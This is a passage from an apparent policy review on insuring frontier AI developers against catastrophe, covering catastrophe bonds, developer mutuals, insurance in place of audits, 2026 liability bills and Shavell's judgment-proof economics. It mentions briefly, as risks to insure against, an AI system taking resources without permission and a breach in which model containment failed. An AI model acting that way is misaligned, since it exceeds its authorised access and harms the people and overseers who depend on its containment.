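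The second claim is doubtful. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but with a $200 billion cap the insurer expects to pay only $20 million. The insurer would therefore lose money by spending $50 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though it would prevent ten times as much expected harm. The cap is also ten times the $20 billion of cover that Trout later estimated one company could buy, so much of the liability below the cap would also be uninsured.

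*Reinsuring AI* proposes filling such gaps with federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. The industry pool is stranger, because it would absorb recurring losses, which private insurers can price most easily. Unless each member's contribution depended on its own record, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

Any state backing also raises a question of fairness. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks what would justify spending public money to underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Trout had already given a fairly good answer. A government cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, so taxpayers carry the risk whether or not anyone pays them for it.

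He would therefore have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run. A public agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. The survey would be scored by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which people give their own answer and predict everyone else's. They earn most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If they expect most of the others to be honest, they earn most by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it calculated that developer's fee. The fees could pay for safety research, with the government adding most to the projects that many developers had chosen to support.

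The fee doesn't depend on anyone making a claim, so it could put a price even on a disaster that left nobody to compensate. The estimates are the weak point, because the scoring method rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about something that has never happened. Trout himself says the method needs more testing.

Weil had earlier proposed using punitive damages to address the same disasters. When a developer caused a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the larger risk. Suppose a careless practice has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing such a near miss, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $5 million a year. Damages of $500 million for each near miss would have the same expected cost, and the developer could actually pay them.

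Trout objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may breach the constitutional right to due process. Some disasters may have no recognisable near misses, and courts would have to guess the odds. In the example, a jury that thought the disaster ten times more likely would award $5 billion. Developers might then decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Weil still defends the idea, because ordinary damages for an uncompensable disaster come too late to deter anyone. Both plans require an estimate of the same unknown probability, but a court would have a real accident to examine, whereas the fee would apply before anything had gone wrong.

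### Making rivals pay

Friedman modelled shared residual liability on the funds through which American insurers pay the claims of insurers that fail. If a court awarded $500 billion against a developer that could pay only $100 billion, the other frontier developers would together owe the remaining $400 billion. Friedman expects them to prepare by watching one another, sharing safety tools, and perhaps founding a mutual insurer. He also proposes an antitrust exemption so that they could make safety agreements without fear of prosecution.

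The plan invites moral hazard, since competitors would pay for a developer's mistakes. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge competitors only after the developer at fault has spent everything it has, so that it loses as much as it would under present law. He worries that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers having competitors pay earlier, through loans that the company would repay.

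A more awkward problem is that his formula for sharing the bill would judge riskiness mostly by size, using measures like computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI. A large developer with excellent security could owe more than a small reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking.

The money might also be unavailable when it is needed. Farquhar and colleagues criticised a similar arrangement among nuclear operators because the companies do not have to set their contributions aside in advance, which leaves the industry with a large uninsured risk. AI developers would be in a worse position, because a catastrophe caused by one would probably reduce the value of all of them just when they had to pay.

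### How a catastrophe bond would work

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. A 2017 paper on pathogen research suggested using them to raise more money than insurers could offer. Reti and Weil have proposed a version for AI.

1. A developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which exists only to hold the money.
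2. Investors buy the bond for, say, $100 million, and the company keeps this sum in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is in effect an insurance premium.
4. If a catastrophe of a defined kind happens, the company releases some or all of the $100 million to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.
5. If no such catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.

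Investors want to be paid much more than they expect to lose, especially when they don't understand the risk. AI Frontiers gives the coupon as the expected loss plus a multiple of it. If the expected loss is 2 percent a year and the multiple is between four and six, the coupon is 10–14 percent, so the developer would pay $10–14 million a year for $100 million of cover on which investors expected to lose $2 million a year.

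To give developers an incentive to improve safety, an independent body would score their practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and those with worse scores would pay a surcharge on their bond's coupon, or interest rate. If a developer with a $100 million bond reduced its coupon from 14 to 12 percent by containing its models better, it would save $2 million a year.

That is not much money for a frontier developer. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, and say such companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Even a discount that eliminated the coupon would be worth only a few percent of that budget. The bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover in total, at most half a percent of the $100 billion of direct damage in the scenario from Trout's company. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion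 within years. Until then, the audits and published risk data that investors would demand would probably affect safety more than the bonds' price would.

The payout also depends on a trigger, and a poorly chosen one could leave victims with nothing after a disaster. The bond could pay only after a court awarded damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay when a defined event was detected, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, but the damage might come from an event that nobody had defined. It could also pay when industry-wide AI losses passed a set total, which avoids arguments over blame but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the rest. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that detecting a defined failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide who received it, though victims would still have to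 wait for that decision.

Investors like to buy catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes in large part because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. Bonds that cover an AI catastrophe would be less attractive, because such a catastrophe would probably also bring down AI shares. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, and that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a warning about the danger. But a lack of buyers might only mean that investors didn't know how to value the bonds.

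The article compares the index to a credit rating and suggests that an industry consortium might run it. Six months later, Weil, a co-author, warned that competition for customers had made credit-rating agencies lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. An index paid for by the developers it scored could become lenient too. It would be safer for bond investors to pay for it, since they lose their money if the score is too generous.

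### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil's warning was about independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to audit AI developers. In most of the proposals, developers would choose and pay their own auditor, so an auditor that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need expertise to do so, and private auditors were proposed because it lacks that expertise.

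Weil proposes replacing the auditor with an insurer, which could hire the same specialists but would also have to pay if they were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but would not have to judge the models itself. Each policy would cover a developer's whole operation for a year, and a major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Insurers charge more when they are unsure about the risk, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine.

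A developer could shop around for a lenient insurer too. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. This is convincing for frequent losses. But an insurer that charges half the right price for a loss expected once in a thousand years will probably look well run for decades, and may take customers from more cautious competitors in the meantime.

Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would bankrupt it. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold insurers liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of any risk the premium does not reflect. For losses beyond private insurance, he suggests Friedman's plan or a government backstop.

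He also argues that many precautions, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what they do, should prevent both small accidents and very large ones. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed, as it would in the gravest scenarios. If he is right, an insurer worried about a $1 billion claim could reduce the chance of a disaster a thousand times larger without pricing that risk. The breach makes this plausible, but one incident is not enough to establish how often small and large accidents share a cause.

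### A narrow mandate and a developers' mutual

Trout begins his later proposal by describing a type of insurance mandate that he thinks would fail. This mandate would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but would let insurers keep their usual exclusions. He expects that insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would comply by using pure captives, insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company.

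Trout's preferred mandate would apply to a few leading developers and to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusions for risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The law would forbid pure captives and require an insurer with a high financial-strength rating. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly premium of 6–10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

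Trout would use that failure to create a new mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers. The government would encourage developers to form it and threaten, if they didn't, to make insurance companies cover them jointly at a higher price. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. It would probably have no competitors, so it could pay for safety research without another insurer taking the benefit.

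At the prices insurers quoted for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120–200 million a year. That is enough for a discount to matter, unlike the coupon on the first catastrophe bonds. But if five members paid $160 million each, the mutual would collect only $800 million a year, so one full claim in the first two years would exceed everything it had collected. The mutual would need reinsurance or a right to demand more money from its members.

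Companies that raise tens of billions of dollars for computing could often pay $2 billion themselves, so the usual reason for a mandate, that developers cannot pay for the harm they cause, also gives little support for one of this size. Trout's case rests more on overconfidence, the race for customers, and the tendency of each developer to leave shared safety research to the others. An outside insurer might correct these faults, but a mutual is owned by the developers that have them, and they could press for premiums that are too low. Trout relies on the required financial rating to prevent this.

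The strongest objection is that insurers may be unable to price the risk well. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) raise this doubt in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, and the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers would struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that an insurer can still require particular precautions as a condition of cover. It can also base premiums on crude measures such as the size of a developer's operations. Such premiums would give developers a reason to deploy less AI, which he thinks would help because competition makes them deploy too much. But they would not reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals.

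### Bills on audits and liability in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is an obvious starting point for a federal insurance mandate. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, but not insurance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil thinks an amendment could link those audits to compulsory insurance. States have also tried to set up independent auditing. Connecticut created a pilot scheme with up to five verification organisations, while a California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed.

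Other proposals would change who is liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing in September a duty for developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. By October, the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to lead to fights over who pays. Many state bills concern smaller harms. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) lists new rights to sue over matters such as faked intimate images and chatbots that endanger children.

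Liability matters to every insurance plan because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold have argued that requiring insurance does little without liability behind it, and Friedman says much the same about his own scheme. An insurer that expects no successful claims can charge almost nothing and has no reason to inspect anyone. Supporters of mandates can reply that a legislature could pass a liability rule and an insurance requirement together, as in Trout's first proposal.

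Liability without compulsory insurance is also a problem. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for any catastrophe their models caused. It counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Developers who publish a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The institute's summary describes no cap on liability and no duty to insure. A developer with $50 billion would have no more financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one, so unlimited liability could deter it less than Trout's capped liability with compulsory cover.

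By contrast, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause catastrophic harm, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Such harm includes 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Where that protection applied, insurers would expect no claims, so even a very dangerous developer could buy liability cover cheaply.

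## What economic theory predicts

Economists have worked out how much less a judgment-proof company (one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause) spends on safety than it should, and when compulsory insurance would make it spend more. Whether insurance has this effect depends mainly on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is.

### Why a firm buys too little precaution

Suppose a firm has $10 billion, and each year it has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $200 billion. It can halve that chance by spending $300 million a year on precautions. This would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year (0.5 percent of $200 billion), well over what the precautions cost. But the firm can lose only the $10 billion it has, so the precautions would save it an average of only $50 million a year. A firm that cares only about its expected profit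 will not buy them.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general version of this argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h,

and the best level of care is the one at which another dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the cost to a firm with assets y as

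x + p(x) min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. A firm that can pay for everything faces the same cost as society and takes the right amount of care. A firm that cannot pay acts as though the accident were only as large as its assets. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes, and in the 1986 model a firm with few enough assets takes none.

Such a firm may also take up an activity that costs society more than it is worth. Even with the precautions, the activity in the example costs society $1.3 billion a year ($300 million for the precautions and $1 billion in remaining expected harm), so it is worth doing only if its benefits exceed that amount. The uninsured firm skips the precautions and expects to lose $100 million a year, so it will go ahead for any profit above that. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear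 plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

The firm has little reason to insure voluntarily, because 95 percent of the premium for $200 billion of cover would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Shavell finds that owners who dislike risk will buy full cover once their assets pass a critical level, but owners who care only about average outcomes will buy none.

### What compulsory cover changes

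Now suppose the law makes the firm carry $100 billion of cover above its own $10 billion, so that the firm pays the first $10 billion of a claim and the insurer pays the next $100 billion. Suppose also that the premium equals the insurer's expected payment and that the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precautions. The premium is $1 billion a year without them and $500 million with them. The precautions now save the firm $550 million a year, made up of $500 million in premiums and the $50 million from before, so it buys them.

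If the insurer can't see the precautions, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the firm takes them. Victims would receive more money after an accident, but the accident would be no less likely. The firm even becomes slightly less careful, because once it has paid a $1 billion premium it has only $9 billion left to lose, and the precautions are worth $45 million to it instead of $50 million. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard.

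The effect is worse if the policy also protects the firm's own money. With $200 billion of cover and a flat premium, the firm would lose no money in an accident, so it would have no financial reason to prevent one. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, concludes that when insurers can't observe care, forbidding liability insurance (as the Soviet Union did) may make people more careful than requiring it.

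The table compares these arrangements. Cover starts above the firm's own $10 billion in every row except the last. For simplicity, the figures leave out the small effect of paying the premium. The cost of operating includes the premium, the firm's own expected loss, and any precautions it buys.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from precautions | Does the firm buy them? | Yearly cost of operating |
|---|---:|---|---:|
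| No insurance | $50 million | No | $100 million |
| $20 billion, risk-based premium | $150 million | No | $300 million |
| $50 billion, risk-based premium | $300 million | Break-even | $600 million |
| $100 billion, risk-based premium | $550 million | Yes | $850 million |
| $190 billion, risk-based premium | $1 billion | Yes | $1.3 billion |
| $100 billion, flat premium | $50 million | No | $1.1 billion |
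| $200 billion from the first dollar, flat premium | Nothing | No | $2 billion |

A flat premium still has the useful effect of raising the cost of operating from $100 million to $1.1 billion, so a firm whose work is worth only $500 million a year would close. Insurers can often measure how much a firm does more easily than how careful it is. Shavell gives the example of oil shipping, where an insurer can charge by the gallon even if it knows little about the crew.

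With a risk-based premium, the precautions are worth 0.5 percent of the firm's assets and cover combined. They are worth $300 million when assets and cover total $60 billion, so the break-even cover is $50 billion. This is two and a half times the roughly $20 billion that Trout thinks one company can buy. A $20 billion policy would still help, because it would raise the most the firm would pay for the same reduction in risk from $50 million to $150 million a year.

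Making the precautions a condition of cover doesn't solve the problem. With $20 billion of cover, the firm and its insurer together stand to lose $30 billion of the $200 billion. The precautions would save them $150 million a year but cost $300 million, so both could do better by agreeing on a policy without the condition and sharing the difference. A government could forbid such policies, but it would then have to know which precautions to demand, and supporters of insurance hoped insurers would find that out.

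With $100 billion of cover, the firm buys the precautions if the insurer lowers the premium by at least half of the resulting fall in its expected payments. The insurer can do this without seeing everything the firm does, and a crude inspection might be enough.

But the insurer has to check the firm's precautions before the accident. Shavell points out that an insurer that cannot watch its customers can refuse to pay those who turn out to have been careless. This threat works in his basic model, where everyone can afford the damages, but not on the firm in the example. That firm would lose its $10 billion in a $200 billion accident whether or not the insurer paid, so a refusal would hurt only the victims. The insurer also couldn't punish the firm with a higher premium the following year, because the firm would be bankrupt.

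### Asset requirements and negligence

A government could instead allow only firms with at least $60 billion in assets to operate. These firms would have enough at stake to buy the precautions, and no insurer would have to observe how careful they were. But the rule would shut out smaller firms whose work was worth more than the harm it risked. Compulsory insurance can also shut out such firms if they can't afford the premium before they have earned anything. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe care, while an asset requirement may be better when they can't.

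The calculations so far assume strict liability, which Trout prefers for AI developers. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing even if the accident happens. The uninsured firm would therefore compare $300 million of precautions with a 1 percent chance of losing everything. It would buy them if it had $30 billion, half of what it would need under strict liability. Shavell found the same general pattern, in which firms too poor to take proper care under strict liability do take it under negligence.

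A negligence rule also reduces the amount of insurance needed. If the firm with $10 billion had to carry another $20 billion of cover, carelessness would cost it $200 million a year in premiums and $100 million in expected losses, which together equal the price of the precautions. The firm would therefore break even on taking precautions with a $20 billion policy, which insurers may be able to sell, whereas strict liability requires a $50 billion policy.

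This result depends on courts knowing which precautions a firm should have taken. Trout says that in practice courts mostly compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so if no firm in a new industry takes the precautions, a court may not find any firm negligent. A careful firm would also ignore the $1 billion of expected harm that remained, and might operate when it shouldn't.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, ranks the two rules in the opposite order when care costs money and not just effort. Victims can no longer claim money that a firm has spent on care, so a firm that may go bankrupt takes some of its precautions at their expense. Shavell notes that this effect matters less as accidents become rarer. In the example, it lowers the effective price of the precautions by only $1.5 million.

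### Other reasons for carelessness

Insurance might correct other faults besides the judgment-proof problem. Trout's 2025 paper offers a framework for deciding when insurance reduces harm overall, after allowing for moral hazard. He first considers why firms would be careless without insurance, and then whether insurers can do anything about it. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and so could gain from a mandate, although other organisations funded the research.

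| Why a firm takes too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| It could not pay the damages | Charge a premium that rises with risk |
| Its rivals would copy its safety research | Fund research for all its customers |
| Its accident would also damage the reputation of its rivals | Hold every customer to a minimum standard |
| It is racing for customers | Enforce a safety code on all the competitors |
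| It expects the government to rescue it | Collect premiums before the disaster |
| Its founders are overconfident about rare events | Model those events and charge for them |
| Its managers expect to leave before anything goes wrong | Turn a distant loss into a yearly bill |

Trout finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof. He asks whether they could pay $20 billion, since insurers could not cover much more than that. In mid-2025 he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but most of the start-ups could not. The leading start-ups have since grown much larger. However, a firm that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay $200 billion, and much of a young company's value lies in staff who could leave after a disaster.

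The owners of a judgment-proof firm may still have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose future profits as well as present assets when a firm goes bankrupt. If the future profits of the firm in the example were worth another $50 billion to its owners, they would stand to lose $60 billion in all, and would just break even on the precautions without insurance. But in the same model, a firm that is more likely to fail from lack of profits than from an accident cuts safety spending to stay in business, and takes even less care than the judgment-proof argument alone would predict.

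A risk-based premium does not correct some of the faults in the table. Suppose a firm has $300 billion and correctly estimates its risk, but is racing a competitor and would rather spend its $300 million on a faster product. It already stands to lose the whole $200 billion in an accident. A fair premium only replaces part of that expected loss with an equal yearly bill. Trout accepts that an insurer using premiums alone would leave the effects of such a race unchanged. To change them, the insurer would have to fund safety research or enforce a code itself.

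Premiums are better at countering overconfidence. Suppose the rich firm's founders put the chance of an accident at one in 10,000, when it is really one in 100. They would expect the precautions to save only $10 million a year. An insurer with a more accurate estimate and $100 billion of cover would take $500 million off the premium if the firm took the precautions, so the founders would buy them even if they still underestimated the risk. With a $20 billion policy, they would expect to save only about $109 million and would not buy them. Trout acknowledges that insurers also lack data about AI accidents, but thinks they are at least used to taking rare disasters seriously.

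### When insurers are likely to succeed

Trout expects the effect of insurance to depend on the type of policyholder, risk, insurer and market. Insurers rarely supervise households, because households are too numerous and keep poor records. A few large companies that employ engineers and keep records are much easier to supervise. Very large policies also push insurers to study a danger in advance, because they can't afford to learn how much it costs from a series of claims.

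Insurers struggle to reward prevention when losses appear long after the behaviour that caused them. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, by which time the careless firm might have closed and the underwriter who set its premium might have moved on. Insurers also struggle when technology changes quickly, when criminals adapt to each new defence, or when nobody can tell which firm caused a loss.

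Specialised insurers are usually better than general ones at encouraging safety, and mutuals are best. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds such as the American oil spill fund, which raises most of its money through a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, so the fund compensates victims without rewarding safety.

A single insurer can keep the benefit of any safety research it pays for, but under a negligence rule it may resist new safety practices. Once a practice becomes normal, courts may expect it of every firm, and the insurer would owe more whenever a customer failed to follow it. Trout gives this as one reason to prefer strict liability. The case for a negligence rule in the worked example is therefore weaker if all the firms share one insurer.

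For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. A few large developers dominate the field and the possible losses are enormous, which should make insurers attentive. But the technology changes quickly, people may misuse it deliberately, and the harm may be hard to trace. Trout does not measure how much each factor matters, so his framework can help in designing an insurance scheme but cannot establish that the scheme would reduce harm.

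### Losses that ruin the insurer

An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose one sells the firm $100 billion of cover but has only $20 billion to pay claims. It can lose at most $20 billion, so it can charge $200 million for the policy instead of $1 billion and still expect to break even. The precautions would then reduce the premium by only $100 million, the same as for a policy that promised only $20 billion of cover.

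Regulators try to prevent this by making insurers hold capital. According to Trout, European rules require enough to survive a year with 99.5 percent confidence, or about one failure in 200 years. If an insurer had only one large risk, the rules would not require it to hold capital against an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening that year, however much damage the accident would do.

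Abraham describes a dilemma for insurers that cover unpredictable risks. If they add a surcharge to build up reserves, customers may find the policy too expensive. If they don't, customers may doubt that the insurer would survive a large claim. A law can force insurers to sell and customers to buy, but customers may then press the government to hold premiums down, which makes the insurer more likely to fail. American states have guaranty funds that pay the claims of failed insurers, up to fairly low limits. Raising those limits would put the remaining insurers at risk from the same disaster.

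The danger grows when many customers can suffer the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer gives ten firms like the one in the example $100 billion of cover each. It expects to pay $10 billion a year in total, whether or not the accidents are independent. If they are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1 in 230. If all ten firms depend on the same software, one flaw could cause every accident together, and the insurer would have a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 trillion. That is almost as much as the combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion.

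The prospect of ruin also gives insurers their best reason to prevent accidents. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat generally doubt that insurers reduce losses, but they make an exception for extreme losses that would hit many customers at once. An insurer that could not survive a disaster will either work hard to prevent it or exclude it from cover, and excluding it is cheaper. Once the insurer excludes the disaster, the firm in the example again saves $50 million a year from its precautions.

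### Expected rescues and unknown odds

Suppose the firm in the example thinks there is an even chance that the government would rescue it after an accident and leave its owners with their $10 billion. The precautions are then worth only $25 million a year to the firm. Trout calls this kind of moral hazard "charity hazard".

Compulsory insurance is a good answer to the problem of firms expecting a government rescue, as long as the government doesn't rescue the insurer as well. A firm pays its premium before any disaster, so one with $100 billion of cover still saves $500 million on its premium by taking the precautions, whatever help it expects later. But if the insurer also counts on a rescue, it can charge less, and the saving shrinks. Trout cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes abroad. But he also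 credits the government's promises of help with persuading private insurers to cover terrorism and nuclear accidents at all.

The calculations also assume that the insurer knows the odds. If it underestimates them tenfold, it will think the precautions reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent and take only $50 million off the premium for $100 billion of cover, so the firm won't pay for the precautions. If it overestimates the odds tenfold, it will charge $10 billion a year, which is everything the firm has.

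Trout points out that a firm's incentive to take care depends on how much a precaution changes its premium, not on the premium's level. An insurer that charged $3 billion when it should have charged $1 billion would still give the firm the right incentive if it offered $500 million off for the precautions. The high premium might drive the firm out of business, but it would not make the firm careless. An insurer may well know that one design is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is.

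High premiums could even encourage precautions. Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss for a risk they don't understand, partly because they have to set aside capital for it. Suppose the premium is three times the expected loss and falls in proportion to the risk. With $20 billion of cover, the precautions would then reduce the premium by $300 million and save the firm $350 million in all, so it would buy them. This is the best reason to think that policies of a realistic size might be enough. But it works only if the extra charge falls along with the risk, which won't happen if the insurer adds the charge because it can't judge the firm's safety or evaluate its precautions.

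### Extinction and smaller accidents

No premium can reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. If one in a hundred of the accidents in the example would kill everyone, the insurer would pay claims only for the other ninety-nine, so it could leave extinction out of the premium. It would offer no discount for a precaution that prevented only extinction, even if it understood the danger perfectly. Higher liability limits, more capital and a government backstop would not change this, but a government fee charged in advance, like the one Trout proposed, could.

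Trout accepts that private insurers can't cover extinction. But he expects measures against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. This is plausible, but he does not test it, and measures that prevent lesser catastrophes may not prevent extinction even if both have the same cause.

Suppose an AI developer has a one-in-ten chance each year of a $1 billion accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Its insurance covers only the accident. Its engineers have time for one of two projects that cost the same. Better testing of routine updates would halve the chance of the accident but not affect the chance of the disaster. Stronger containment of new models would reduce the chance of each by a fifth.

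Testing saves the insurer $50 million a year and containment saves it $20 million, so testing earns the larger discount. Containment is much better for everyone else, because it also prevents $100 million a year of expected harm from the disaster. Although the two kinds of accident share a cause here, the insurance directs the engineers away from fixing it. If the developer could do both projects, the insurance would help, since containment would earn its own discount.

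Fewer small accidents could also make the disaster more likely. They would lower the developer's premium, and it might use the savings to expand. If the chance of the disaster grows in proportion to the developer's size, a developer that halved its small accidents and doubled in size would be twice as likely to cause it. Small accidents also give warning of larger ones, so a developer that stopped having them might wrongly conclude that its systems were safe. Data on leaking fuel tanks can show whether premiums reduce ordinary accidents, but not whether they reduce the chance of a different kind of disaster.

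This is a reason to favour policies that cover large catastrophes explicitly, as Trout recommends, because the insurer then has a reason to study such catastrophes. But the insurer would still have no financial reason to prefer a precaution that prevented extinction over one that prevented only the largest loss it could pay.

### Insurers that profit from danger

Avraham and Porat argue that insurers as a group need risk to persist. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, they argue that if insurers could jointly set the amount of risk in society, they would choose somewhat more than is best for everyone else. Insurers wouldn't choose the maximum, because very high premiums would drive customers away.

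Suppose the insurer in the worked example charges 10 percent more than its expected payments for $100 billion of cover. It earns $100 million a year if the firm doesn't take the precautions and $50 million if the firm does. If the firm adopts them just after paying a year's premium, the insurer's expected payments fall by $500 million and it keeps the saving. At renewal, a competitor can offer the firm a lower price, and whichever insurer wins the business earns only $50 million a year.

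Avraham and Porat's main example is the driverless car. They cite forecasts that it will cut fatal accidents by 90 percent and shrink car insurance, the industry's largest business, by 60 percent by 2050. They say that insurers have tried to delay its adoption by lobbying for more regulation and raising doubts about its safety. They add that American insurers are largely exempt from federal antitrust law, which makes it easier for them to act together.

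The evidence that insurers deliberately preserve risk is thin. An insurer might want stricter rules for driverless cars because it is unsure whether they are safe, and car insurers also campaigned for airbags. Avraham and Porat decline to judge whether insurers intend to keep risks high. Their argument is stronger where insurers don't compete, because no rival would offer a firm a lower price for being safer. This counts against having a single insurer for AI developers unless its customers own it, since Avraham and Porat accept that such mutuals are more willing to prevent losses.

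A stronger objection is that insurers shift losses onto other people. A driver with a dashboard camera can produce the recording when the other driver caused a crash, and claim the camera was broken when he caused it himself. His insurer pays less, but the roads are no safer. In the worked example, suppose the firm could spend $50 million a year on lawyers who would halve the chance of a court holding it responsible. The lawyers would save the firm and its insurer as much as the $300 million of precautions would, for a sixth of the price. Strict liability would leave the lawyers less to argue about, but they could still dispute whether the firm caused the accident.

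A mutual would face the same temptation, because its members also save money when they escape blame. It also couldn't pay out more than its members own. If five firms with $10 billion each formed a mutual that could draw on everything they owned, they would have $50 billion at stake together. Precautions at one firm would save the group $250 million a year, which is still less than the $300 million they cost.

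## Experiments and statistical studies of insured behaviour

Researchers have tested whether people take less care when precautions do not affect the price of their insurance, and whether they take more care when precautions earn a discount. Theory predicts both, but the evidence for the second is stronger. Premiums that rose with the risk appear to have prevented thousands of fuel leaks in Michigan, although the comparison was with another kind of insurance rather than with no insurance.

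### Protection against floods

In theory, people who dislike risk treat compulsory insurance and their own spending on limiting losses as substitutes, as Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette (2023) note in *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* If a government makes homeowners insure against floods, they may therefore stop buying flood barriers.

*Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) describes a laboratory game used to test for moral hazard. All 357 participants had compulsory cover and chose how much to invest in reducing flood damage. The researchers varied the chance of a disaster, the size of the deductible and the financial rewards for protection. They concluded that moral hazard is less of a problem where disasters are unlikely, and that a premium discount can increase spending on protection.

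The absence of moral hazard in the first result may mean only that people would have taken little care even without insurance. Suppose a barrier costs $600 a year and would prevent $20,000 of damage in a flood. If the chance of a flood is 10 percent a year, the barrier saves an uninsured owner $2,000 a year on average, so she buys it, but with full insurance she might not. If the chance is 1 percent, the barrier saves only $200 a year, and she does without it whether or not she is insured. The result is therefore not reassuring about rare disasters that harm other people, where a precaution can be well worth its cost even though nobody takes it.

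Surveys of homeowners give similar results. In *Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets*, Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) applied four statistical models to survey data from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. But surveys can miss moral hazard if careful people are more likely to buy insurance, which economists call advantageous selection. Suppose cautious people would spend $1,000 on protection without insurance and $800 with it, while reckless people spend $300 either way. If only the cautious people buy insurance, the survey will show insured people spending $500 more than uninsured people, even though insurance reduced each insured person's spending by $200.

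An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets which insurance. *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports such an experiment with 2,111 Dutch homeowners who lived on floodplains. Some were assigned compulsory public insurance and others voluntary private insurance, with or without a discount for protecting their homes.

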